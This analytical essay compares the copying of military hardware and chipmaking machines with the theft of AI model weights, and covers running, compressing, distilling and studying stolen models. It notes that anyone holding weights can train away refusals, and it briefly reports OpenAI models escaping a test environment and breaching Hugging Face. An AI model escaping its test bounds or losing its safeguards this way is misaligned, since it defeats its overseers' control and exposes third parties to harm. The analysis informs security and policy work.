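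Suppose each part has one chance in 100,000 of a defect that stops the machine working, and that defects occur independently. A machine with 1,000 parts then has a 99% chance of having no such defect. With 300,000 parts the chance is about 5%, and the makers would have to cut the defect rate to one in 30 million to get back to 99%. The number of possible conflicts between parts grows even faster, since 1,000 parts make about 500,000 pairs and 300,000 make 45 billion. Real aircraft tolerate defects better than this example suggests, because most parts never affect each other and engineers add back-up systems. But the original makers spent years finding and removing faults, and a copier who makes his own parts introduces new ones.

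The number of parts is only a rough measure of difficulty, however. Hardesty counted about 105,000 in the B-29, a third of the figure for a fighter of the 2010s, so people evidently disagree about what counts as a part. But if a modern fighter really has only three times as many parts as a bomber that the Soviets copied in two years, the number of parts cannot be the main obstacle.

Software has grown much more. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 had 1.7 million, and the F-35 had 5.6 million. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, mention 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the Phantom would have had about six defects, the F-22 about 10,000 and the F-35 about 33,000. To someone who examined only its airframe, the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft to enter service,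 would have seemed unable to fly. It could not taxi in a straight line without its flight-control software, which drew on more than twenty years of work by dozens of people.

Modern weapons also need more precise manufacturing. In turbofans, the jet engines that modern fighters use, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. On the F-117, three screw heads that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch made the aircraft more visible to radar.

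The knowledge needed to avoid such mistakes is now spread across large organisations. About fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from the F-35 team could bring only a fraction of what it knew. Experience in civilian industry also helps less than it did. During the First World War, the carmaker Rolls-Royce took less than a year to produce a reliable aircraft engine. Today, even a company that makes military aircraft may not understand warships.

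Some of Gilli and Gilli's examples have little to do with complexity, though. The spy John Walker's ring gave the Soviet Union information on making quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Gilli and Gilli also cite Fogbank, the warhead material that American factories struggled to make again. A propeller has very few parts and Fogbank is a single material, but their makers lacked the necessary process knowledge or machines.

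### A battleship and a stealth fighter

Their two main cases are Germany's imitation of HMS *Dreadnought* and China's imitation of the F-22. The Royal Navy commissioned *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship armed mainly with big guns, in 1906. Germany had little more than ten years' experience building warships. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had even obstructed German research on turbines, the engines that gave the new ship its speed.

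Yet Germany took only three to five years to copy the design, according to Gilli and Gilli. By 1911 even German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines, and six-inch armour from the steelmaker Krupp was about as effective as eight-inch British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, according to figures Gilli and Gilli quote.

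China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. The F-22, which entered service in 2005, is very hard to see on radar, can cruise faster than sound without afterburners, and combines data from many sensors for its pilot. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22.

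Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 clearly inferior to the F-22. Its sides and rear were too visible to radar, its engines were too weak for supersonic cruising, and its flight software still had problems. Like the F-22, it had taken about twenty years to develop. They cited a price of $100 million to $120 million for the J-20, against $143 million for the F-22, and put the saving at 14% to 20%, although those prices work out to a saving of 16% to 30%.

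Their evidence on the J-20's sensors is thinner. They had little information about its radar or how it combined data, and reasoned that both were probably poor because China had struggled with easier things. They also mention that the United States would have had to spend $10 billion to restart F-22 production six years after stopping it, but that total does not separate the cost of lost knowledge from the cost of new tools and suppliers.

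Neither Germany nor China had the hardware it was imitating. Germany worked from intelligence and its own designs, and China from stolen files and the wreck of an older aircraft. The two cases are therefore better evidence about imitation in general than about taking hardware apart.

### What the critics objected to

Robert Farley, a specialist in military technology, doubted that the two cases were comparable. He argued that *Dreadnought* mostly rearranged existing technology, whereas stealth required new research. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the F-22 also improved on existing technology, including the F-117's stealth and the engines of 1970s fighters. They added that *Dreadnought* was the most complex weapon of its time, and that their theory was about change over 150 years.

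This reply does not address a larger difference between the cases, which is how prepared each country was. Gilli and Gilli treat Germany and China as equally unprepared at the start, but they attribute much of Germany's success to Krupp's steelmaking and the German chemical industry. China had no aircraft-engine maker of that standard. Germany may have succeeded because it was better prepared, not because battleships were simpler. Gilli and Gilli could answer, consistent with their theory, that a good steel industry was enough preparation in 1906 but would not be now. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

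Farley also pointed out that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. In the second part of their reply in The Diplomat, Gilli and Gilli answered that being second helps comparatively little when an aircraft must evade a rival's best radar. They found it more remarkable that stealth had spread so slowly, since a Soviet physicist had published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962.

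Farley argued in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that copying is also slow because export controls and intellectual property law keep China from buying key elements of the industrial base it needs. He thought Gilli and Gilli had neglected the arms trade, through which countries sell technology willingly. If he is right, some of China's difficulties result from policy and would shrink if the policy changed.

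The article disputed the views of the political scientist Michael Horowitz, among others. He had written that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and had warned that armed forces might quickly reverse-engineer foreign systems as those systems drew more on commercial technology. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in *Correspondence* (2019), where Gilli and Gilli also replied. A stealth fighter is a poor test of Horowitz's warning because stealth has hardly any commercial use.

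Mauro Gilli told Gady that the most common objection was that a sufficiently determined government will succeed. He answered that China had been working on turbofans for fighters since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

### Chinese fighters in 2026

In November 2018, three of the four J-20s that performed at the Zhuhai air show had Russian engines, which Gilli and Gilli took as a sign that the Chinese ones were unreliable. At the 2021 show, J-20s flew with Chinese engines. By 2026 China had more than 300 J-20s, according to National Security Journal. Each has two engines, so the fleet needs over 600, plus spares.

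The size of the fleet is consistent with the 2019 article, which predicted that copying would be slow and expensive, not that China would fail. It also shows that China's engine trouble did not prevent mass production. It is much harder to judge whether the J-20 has become as good as the F-22, since the two have never fought.

China may not need its fighters to be as good as American ones. Wong, in *China's Copycat Fighter*, considers China's second stealth fighter, the J-35, inferior to the American F-35 but good enough, and cheap enough, to take sales from it. The Strategist's *Something old, something new* describes "good enough" as a working principle of Chinese aircraft design. For example, China still builds a bomber based on the Soviet Tu-16 of the 1950s, but with a new front fuselage, newer engines and modern electronics.

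Better aircraft alone would not give China what the United States gets from stealth. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports on a US Air Force analysis of how China interprets the American programme. The analysis concludes that the Chinese overestimate the importance of advanced technology, and that the United States succeeded by using stealth as one component of a combined air campaign. The Air Force has an interest in that conclusion, but the Chinese could hardly have learned the importance of a combined campaign from the wreck of the F-117.

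### Airframes before engines

China's J-11 fighter is a better test of copying from hardware because China had the complete original. After the Soviet collapse, it bought two dozen Russian Su-27s and later negotiated a licence to assemble more, according to USNI News' *China's Military Built with Cloned Weapons* (2015). Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble the aircraft from imported parts and make key materials. In 2004 China broke the agreement and set out to build its own version, the J-11B, with a Chinese engine, the WS-10.

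The airframe was easier to copy because Chinese workers had already been assembling it. China's engines were much worse than the Russian ones. Gilli and Gilli cite a report that at one point they needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 for the Su-27's. The figure is undated, so it does not show how long the problem lasted. But the choice of Russian engines for Zhuhai in 2018 suggests that China still did not fully trust its own fourteen years after it broke the licence.

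The J-15, a carrier fighter that China copied from a Russian Su-33 bought from Ukraine, had similar trouble. Its engines were so weak that it could take off from the carrier's ramp with only half its fuel or only four missiles. Taking off from a ramp without a catapult limits any heavy fighter, so copying may not fully explain the J-15's limits. Gilli and Gilli blame the flight-control software for several fatal accidents.

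Comparing jet engines from different periods supports Gilli and Gilli better than comparing a battleship with a fighter. The Soviet Union bought the Rolls-Royce Nene in 1946 and had a copy in production about two years later. China had access to Rolls-Royce turbofans in the 1970s and later to Russian engines, but was still struggling in 2018. The main change between the two cases was in materials and precision. Since the 1970s, American fighter engines have used single-crystal nickel alloys with heat-resistant coatings, and an impurity in a turbine blade's casting or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong diameter can cause disaster. Analysing a finished blade does not necessarily teach a copier how to cast one.

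A copy that flies can also be far from reliable. The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), also by Gilli and Gilli, says that the Soviets obtained plans of the Concorde airliner but made little progress with them. However, the Soviet Tu-144 flew two months before Concorde, though it carried passengers for less than a year.

The outside of an aircraft is usually the easiest part to reproduce. China's KJ-600 radar aircraft has a four-fin tail like the American E-2 Hawkeye's, and on both aircraft only one of the two inner fins has a moving rudder. *The Strategist* comments that this arrangement works on the Hawkeye, so there was no reason to change it.

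An American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran in 2011, and Iran later claimed to have copied it. Gilli and Gilli saw no evidence that Iran had copied more than the frame, because the model on display lacked landing gear. They also warn in the same article that people can learn almost nothing about a modern weapon by looking at it. The display model is therefore weak evidence either way, especially since it may not have resembled what the engineers had in the workshop.

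### A lithography machine in Shenzhen

Making the most advanced computer chips requires the newest lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. These machines may be even harder to copy than a fighter engine. The Dutch company ASML makes them, and the United States has barred China from buying them. In December 2025, Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year that filled nearly an entire factory floor.

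According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced a working chip. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said earlier in 2025 that China would need "many, many years". He was wrong if he meant a prototype, but he may still be right about a machine a chip factory could use.

The builders had both people and hardware from ASML. Reuters describes them as a team of former ASML engineers. Asia Times says the team included such engineers and was part of a wider effort involving thousands of people, coordinated by the Chinese company Huawei. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) adds that they used parts from older ASML machines. These articles all rely on the same Reuters investigation, so they do not confirm one another.

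None of the reports measures how much the old parts and the engineers each contributed. The parts presumably saved the team from making some components that Chinese suppliers could not, and the engineers would have known what the parts were for and how to adjust them. As with the Soviet Tu-70 airliner, which had American wings, the prototype does not show whether the country's own factories could make those parts.

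The Shenzhen project still weakens one of Gilli and Gilli's arguments. They expected little from a single defector because each engineer knows only a small part of the whole, but a country that recruits a team can assemble more of that knowledge. Even with the team, however, China still needs organisation and industry. Reuters' sources said that Beijing wanted the machine to make chips by 2028, but that 2030, five years after the prototype, was more realistic. A later Reuters report, *China starts production home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, still put production years away.

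### Complexity, materials or experience?

Complexity, difficult materials and an inexperienced copier often occur together, so this table compares objects that combine them differently. Its middle columns are rough judgements.

| Object | Parts | Materials and processes new to the copier | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber | About 105,000 | Many, but Soviet industry could adapt most of them | Copy flew in about 2 years |
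| *Dreadnought* | Many | Few, thanks to Krupp | Germany caught up in 3 to 5 years |
| Chinese fighter engine | Fewer than the whole aircraft | Many | Overhauls every 30 hours at one point |
| Quiet submarine propeller | Very few | Very accurate milling | Soviet machines could not make it |
| Fogbank | One material | An impurity nobody had noticed | First refurbished warhead a year late |

Unfamiliar materials and processes explain these results much better than the number of parts does. Two objects with very many parts caused less trouble than a propeller and a single material. The copier's experience matters largely because it determines which processes are unfamiliar. The JB-2 also fits this explanation, since any American car factory could work with sheet steel.

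Experience also affects how much a copier can do with what it obtains. In The Washington Post, Gilli and Gilli write that stolen data is most useful to a country that is "almost there" and has only one or a few problems left. The F-117's engineers estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost, so obtaining a missing detail at that stage could be very valuable, while a country further behind would not know how to use it.

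Complexity still makes copying harder. A machine with more kinds of parts is likely to need more processes that the copier has never used, all of which he must master before the machine works. It also has more software, which he cannot measure as he would a bracket. But a complex machine made by familiar methods may be easier to copy than a simple one made by a method known only in the original factory. Five objects chosen because they were already well known cannot prove this, and the EUV machine does not help settle it because it is extreme in every respect.

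### Copying something that keeps changing

A copier cannot begin until he has a specimen or the plans, and the maker can improve the design in the meantime. In 2016 China bought 24 Russian Su-35s, a heavily upgraded descendant of the Su-27 it had copied. Gilli and Gilli did not know why China bought them, but thought the purchase was a sign that it could not build an equivalent. A country that had only just learned to make a Su-27 would have had to start again to copy the Su-35.

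Opponents' radar and signal processing also improve, so an aircraft that exactly matched the F-22 of 2005 would be easier to detect today than the F-22 was then. Copies of chipmaking machines can also be outdated by the time they are produced. According to Reuters, China was starting in 2026 to produce its own version of an older kind, which uses deep ultraviolet light, while its prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine was still years from production.

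A copier gains most when the original maker stops production. The United States stopped producing the F-22 in 2011, the year China's J-20 first flew, after buying 194 aircraft. China has since built well over a hundred more J-20s than that.

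## What could the holder of a stolen AI model do with it?

Chinese engineers who had foreign fighters to study still had to learn to build the engines. Someone who steals an AI model skips that stage, because the copied file is already the finished product. Several companies publish the weights of very large models, and people who had no part in training these open-weight models have run, compressed and adapted them. Their experience gives some idea of what a thief could do.

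### The files that make up a model

A language model repeatedly calculates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it uses in this calculation. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own servers instead of using the maker's cloud service, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains.

The weights take up nearly all of the model's storage space, but the holder also needs a description of the architecture and a tokenizer. The description sets out how the software should use the weights in its calculations, and the tokenizer converts text into numbered tokens and back.

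A thief who got only the weights could work out part of the architecture. The weights are stored as large tables, whose sizes show how many layers the model has and how wide they are, but the tables don't show some other settings. For example, Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, contains 128 "experts", or specialised sub-networks. According to news.at, it uses only four of them at each step, plus one that it always uses. The tables would show that there are 128 experts, but not that the model uses four at a time. The thief could try two, four and eight and see which gave the most sensible text. This would take minutes, whereas testing a copied engine can take days. A missing tokenizer would be a bigger problem, because the model outputs numbers and the thief would have no list for converting them into text.

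Running a trained model, called inference, requires software, electricity, people who can keep a server working, and accelerators, which are chips that do many calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processors, or GPUs. Stealing the model's files provides none of these, but much of the software is free and companies rent out the servers.

### An exact copy

A stolen model can be expected to be useful mainly because a digital copy is exact. Unlike Tupolev's engineers, the holder doesn't have to match alloys or guess tolerances. The copy even includes features whose importance the makers never noticed, like the impurity in Fogbank. The holder can use the result of training without knowing what data the developer used or which earlier attempts failed.

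At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the main American developers. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click if it stole the weights of an advanced model (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Reuters).

Khanna is right that copying is easy once a thief has access, but besides the best current model, a lead in AI includes enough chips to run it for millions of people and the ability to train a better one.

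Gilli and Gilli make the less alarming argument that stolen data mostly helps countries that can nearly build the weapon already. This does not apply well to someone who only wants to use a stolen model, because the weights are already finished, whereas a fighter's plans describe something that a factory still has to build. The argument applies better to the software, chips and skills that the holder has to supply.

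### Fitting a trillion numbers into memory

Mistral offered Large 4 as an online preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights of an improved version on 29 October. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters. The main version stores each one in one byte (8 bits), so the weights should take up about 1.05 terabytes (TB). Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists the published files at 1.06 TB.

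To answer quickly, a server has to hold all of the model's parameters in its accelerators' memory. Each token uses only about 49 billion of them, but the next token may need different experts.

Nvidia's H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB. The weights fit with 68 GB to spare, but the server also needs room for a cache of intermediate results for every conversation in progress. According to Digital Matters, the published instructions for vLLM, a free program for running models, put the weights at about 128 gibibytes (137 GB) per GPU, which leaves less than 4 GB on each GPU for everything else. The set-up that vLLM's developers verified for H200s uses two servers with 16 GPUs in total. One server is enough with Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs, since eight of those have 2.1 terabytes.

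A holder with less hardware can compress the model by storing each number less precisely. Mistral itself published a 4-bit version, which needs four Nvidia B200 GPUs according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of other developers' models, shrank the model much further. Its guide to running the model, also titled *Mistral Large 4*, reports how often each version chose the same next token as the original.

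| Version | Size | Average bits per parameter | Same next token as original | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 8-bit | 1,060 GB | 8.1 | (original) | Eight B300s or 16 H200s |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 610 GB | 4.6 | Not given | Four B200s |
| Unsloth, 4-bit | 605 GB | 4.6 | 97.8% | 630 GB of memory |
| Unsloth, 2-bit | 378 GB | 2.9 | 95.6% | Apple desktop with 512 GB |
| Unsloth, 1-bit | 233 GB | 1.8 | 90.6% | Apple desktop with 256 GB |

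Unsloth says the smallest version keeps 91% of the original's accuracy, but this figure measures how often the two models choose the same token, not how often their answers are correct. The smallest version chooses a different token about once in every eleven, or nearly 50 times in a 500-token answer. Many of these differences will be harmless, such as one synonym for another, but one wrong character can stop a program from working. The percentages show that someone without a data centre could run some version of the model, but they don't measure how well it would manage a long task.

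### What outsiders did with open-weight models

Outsiders were ready for Large 4 on the day its weights came out. Unsloth had already posted a compressed version (*Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*) on Hugging Face, the website where Mistral published the originals. Hugging Face also had a guide to the model that day, merve's *Welcome Le Chonk* (2026). By 30 October, Lautier reported, Microsoft was offering the model through its cloud.

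A thief would probably be slower than Unsloth, which had Mistral's help. Unsloth thanked Mistral for "day zero access", which presumably means it received the files before the public did. Mistral also supplied the architecture description, the tokenizer and working examples, and it wanted vLLM and similar programs to support the model.

Mistral released its previous large model, Large 3, with less preparation. In its description of the model, Mistral regretted not having had time to add it to Transformers, a widely used software library, and invited outsiders to do so. People could still run the model with another library, vLLM, on a single server with eight H200 GPUs. Mistral had used 3,000 H200s to train it, 375 times as many, but someone who obtains the weights does not have to repeat the training.

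Running the model well required knowledge that was not in the weights. Prem AI's *How to Self-Host Mistral Large 3* warns that users must choose Mistral's own format for the tokenizer, the configuration and the weights. Otherwise vLLM may split the text into different tokens, which makes the answers worse without producing an error message. The answers worsen most when the model has to call other programs.

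Compressing a model can make it perform worse. According to vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, the 4-bit version also runs on older Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and H100, but performs worse when the input is longer than about 64,000 tokens. It was also slightly worse at some tasks with images, probably because the people who compressed it had tuned the compression mainly on text.

Someone with a stolen model would have to find such faults himself. But if he could also get an account with the developer's online service, he could ask both the same questions and compare the answers, using the service as a reference the way Tupolev's engineers used the flyable B-29.

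Other companies have put open-weight models to commercial use. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American businesses were already using Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models were cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best available. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the programming tool Cursor, among the report's examples. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

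These companies had not trained the models, so their experience is good evidence that people can use a model without knowing how its makers produced it. But they employ many capable software engineers, and an organisation without such people might do much worse.

Another weakness of open-weight models as evidence is that they are not the models a thief would most want. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Large 4 came tenth of 23 models on one independent index, behind the best closed models and the leading Chinese open ones. A closed model might be larger, or have an unusual architecture that public software cannot run without changes.

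### Escaping the developer's rules

When people use a model through its developer's service, the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can't do any of this when someone runs their own copy.

Hugging Face used this freedom in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into its systems during a test. Its investigators used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, because the safety restrictions on commercial models usually block the questions they needed to ask (The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026)). The same freedom would also help an attacker.

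Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training is part of the weights. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks on average. But Maier points out that anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with further training, which the 96.6% does not reflect. A thief's copy may therefore be most valuable for work the developer would refuse to do for him.

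### The cost of running it

For ordinary work, running a stolen model could easily cost more than paying the developer for access. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. Digital Matters calculates that renting an eight-GPU server to run the model becomes cheaper only if the server produces about 17,000 tokens a second, day and night. These figures imply a rent of nearly $130 an hour, or about $3,100 a day, whereas someone who needs only a million tokens a day could buy them from Mistral for $2.10.

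If the developer charged ten times Mistral's price, the server would pay for itself at 1,700 tokens a second, which a large organisation might well use. A thief may also be willing to pay extra to run the model himself, because the developer won't sell to him or because he doesn't want the developer to see his questions.

A company that hoped to take the developer's customers would need far more hardware than an intelligence agency that wanted a few hundred copies working on its own problems. If a server did produce 17,000 tokens a second and each user needed 50, it could serve 340 people at once. The agency could then make do with one or two servers, but a million simultaneous users would require about 2,900 servers with 23,500 GPUs. Mistral trained Large 4 on only 3,800 GPUs.

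These numbers also depend on the software. Developers write their own code for running their models, and a thief who didn't get it would have to use public programs or write his own. If the replacement ran at half the speed, he would need twice as many servers to do the same work.

A commercial service also gives its model tools, such as web search and programs for running code. Many of these tools have public substitutes, and Unsloth's guide explains how to connect a downloaded model to several of them. But a model trained to use its developer's private tools might work less well with the substitutes.

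The holder would find it harder to replace what developers learn from their users. Maier notes that Mistral saw some people misusing its models for cyberattacks in live traffic and is adjusting its safeguards. Someone who keeps a stolen model secret has few users, so he will see fewer faults, and he can't report them to the people who know the model best. The House Homeland Security Committee warned that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss. Someone in China with a stolen American model would have the same problem, because he could be sure only of how it behaved in situations he had tried.

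### How quickly it ages

Unlike an engine, a copy of the weights does not wear out. It will give the same quality of answers in ten years if its holder still has hardware and software that can run it. But its information about the world is not updated after training ends, and other models improve.

A developer can quickly improve on a model that has been stolen. The Large 4 preview that Mistral launched on 6 October scored 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. After three more weeks of training, the released version scored 41% and used 30% fewer output tokens. If somebody had stolen the preview on its first day, Mistral would have been giving away a clearly better model 23 days later. This is only one test, and Mistral measured the preview's score itself.

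The research group Epoch AI found in 2026 that the leading model on its index of AI capabilities stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. A thief who needs several weeks to obtain a model and get it working may therefore never have the best one, and would have to steal again to keep up.

Having the best model matters much more for some uses than for others. A company selling a stolen model would lose customers to whoever had a better one. A holder using it for cyberattacks might face defenders using a newer model to find and repair the same weaknesses. But a model that can translate intercepted messages or write routine software will do so just as well after better models appear.

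A stolen model is less out of date when first used than a copied weapon such as the Tu-4, which Soviet factories took years to produce. The holder only has to get the files running, which may take days or weeks if public software supports the architecture.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights by December 2026, and Alper wrote that autumn that few cases of stolen weights were known. In January 2024, however, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of one of the company's older models. The file was in a common format, so outsiders could run it with existing software. But the model was not one of the world's best, and Mistral had already given it to customers.

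Most public accusations concern distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese firms DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities, but the firm still has to train its own model and does not get an exact copy, as it would by stealing the weights.

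If these accusations are true, they are slight evidence that the firms did not have Claude's weights, since a firm with its own copy would hardly need thousands of fake accounts to query it. They are much weaker evidence of what an intelligence service might have, because it would have good reasons not to share a stolen model with commercial companies.

The lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring either. The Americans knew which B-29s had failed to return, but a developer whose files have been copied still has the originals and may not notice the theft. It may also choose not to disclose a theft it discovers. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, asked the five companies about every known attempt to get at their weights, which suggests that even he did not have a full account. The November House report has a classified annex, and governments may know of cases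 that they have not made public.

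## Would a stolen AI model help its holder build the next one?

Soviet factories learned a great deal from the Tu-4 because they had to make its parts. Copying a model's files teaches the holder nothing about training, because he doesn't have to make anything. He has complete product knowledge, since he can inspect every weight and run the model as often as he likes. But he also needs process knowledge to build a successor from scratch. He has to decide what text to train on, in what proportions and in what order. He needs tasks for reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts problems and software rewards good results. His engineers must also keep thousands of chips working together for weeks.

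The developer's staff have this know-how, and some of it is in their documents and code. The finished weights contain no direct record of it. They contain nothing from failed training runs, because those runs produced other weights, which the developer presumably threw away.

### What the weights reveal about training

Outsiders can learn something about a model without stealing it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sent queries to OpenAI's models through its ordinary paid service. For two small models, ada and babbage, they used the answers to reconstruct the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible token. This cost less than $20 and showed that the layers were 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. The researchers also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its whole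 last layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

A theoretical follow-up, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), is about whether an efficient algorithm could reconstruct certain simplified language models entirely from queries. But all of this work recovers knowledge of the product, which a thief with the weights would already have. The thief would be more interested in research that uses a model's weights to infer how it was trained.

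In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues tried to approximate the data used in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing "base" model further on a small set of examples. Subtracting the base weights from the final weights gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. One can also calculate how training on any given text would change the base model. The researchers searched a large public collection for texts whose combined effect pointed in the same direction as the real change. They chose the texts one at a time, so that each added something to those already chosen, and used the final model to label them. They had only the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so they approximated the stages in between by averaging the two sets in different proportions.

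They then trained a model on a thousand of these texts and compared it with models trained on random texts and on the original data. The last two rows give perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Task | Random texts | Selected texts | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | 66% correct | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 types | 40% correct | 60% | 88% |
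| Telling good film reviews from bad | 55% correct | 64% | 81% |
| Predicting web text, 3-billion-parameter model | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |
| Predicting web text, 1-billion-parameter model | 4.15 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

The method closed nearly two thirds of the gap between random and original data for news, but only a third for film reviews. With the smallest web-text model, choosing the most predictable texts worked almost as well, giving a perplexity of 2.63.

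The researchers recovered a substitute for the original data. In the web-text tests, the selected texts were hardly closer to the originals in vocabulary or meaning than random ones. That may not matter to someone who only wants a working model, just as Tupolev's engineers could manage with Soviet sheet metal of a different thickness. But the method also requires the base model, the number of training steps and the rule by which training adjusted the weights, and someone who stole only the finished model might have none of these. The experiments also used just 10,000 fine-tuning examples. The original training of a large model uses far more text, and Morris and colleagues note that a model may not have room to memorise it all. If so, nobody could recover all of it from the weights.

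A thief might still be able to estimate what kinds of text the developer used most. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) studied models whose training text is public, so it could count how often each term occurred. It compared these counts with the simplicity of the formulas that connect related facts inside the model, such as a country and its capital, and found that the formulas gave hints of the training data's make-up. Even a good estimate would not show the text's source, how the developer cleaned it or when in training the developer used it.

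Another idea is to give the weights to a language model and ask what they show. In an experiment from *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Anthropic's Claude received the middle of a small network that predicts text one character at a time. Claude could analyse the numbers with a programming tool but was not allowed to run the network. It had to name the language or kind of text in the training data, state its confidence and explain its evidence.

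*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) explains that even a correct answer to such a question proves little, because language models have absorbed a lot of information about public datasets and may guess a likely dataset without getting anything from the weights. The task was also far easier than a thief's. The network has four layers and about seven million weights, while Mistral Large 4 has about 150,000 times as many weights.

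Unlike the B-29 that Tupolev copied, a stolen language model will usually answer questions about how it was made, but its answers may be unreliable. Developers collect the training text before the training takes place, so the text can't record how that training went, and they have little reason to add their own notes on failed runs. The model may therefore give a plausible answer based on published papers about other models, and its holder would have no easy way to tell which details were true of this one.

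Text that the model has memorised is better evidence. Researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce individual examples from their training data. If a stolen model completes a long passage from an obscure document exactly, its developer almost certainly trained it on that document or a copy. This helps to identify the data, but it does not show how the developer scheduled the training or which experiments it abandoned.

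### Training the stolen model further

The holder can avoid many of these problems by continuing to train the stolen model. Fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training. Morris and colleagues point out that the examples often take up less than a gigabyte, while a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes at the usual precision. Further training can also change a model a great deal. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from a base model it already had, and Mistral clearly improved Large 4 with three more weeks of training.

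But both companies were working on their own models and knew what had gone into them. Training a model on new material can make it worse at things it used to do well. Developers can reduce this damage by mixing in some of the earlier data, which the thief does not have. He could ask the model to write substitutes, then test the retrained model against the copy he started with. This would take chips and trial and error, but unlike engineers who ruined a captured engine, he could go back to the original if it went wrong.

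Further training normally leaves the model's size and architecture unchanged. The Soviet R-2, a stretched V-2, was a similar improvement on an existing design. To get a much larger model, or one with a different design, the holder would need to train most or all of the weights himself.

### Distillation

The holder can also distil the stolen model into a new one with any architecture. Distillation does not require theft, because anyone with access to a model can save its answers. The accusations that American companies made in 2026 give some idea of what rival developers want from distillation.

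The three firms had very unequal shares of the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic complained of in February, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September, Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, and reported much larger numbers. The later figures in this table come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

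| Firm | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

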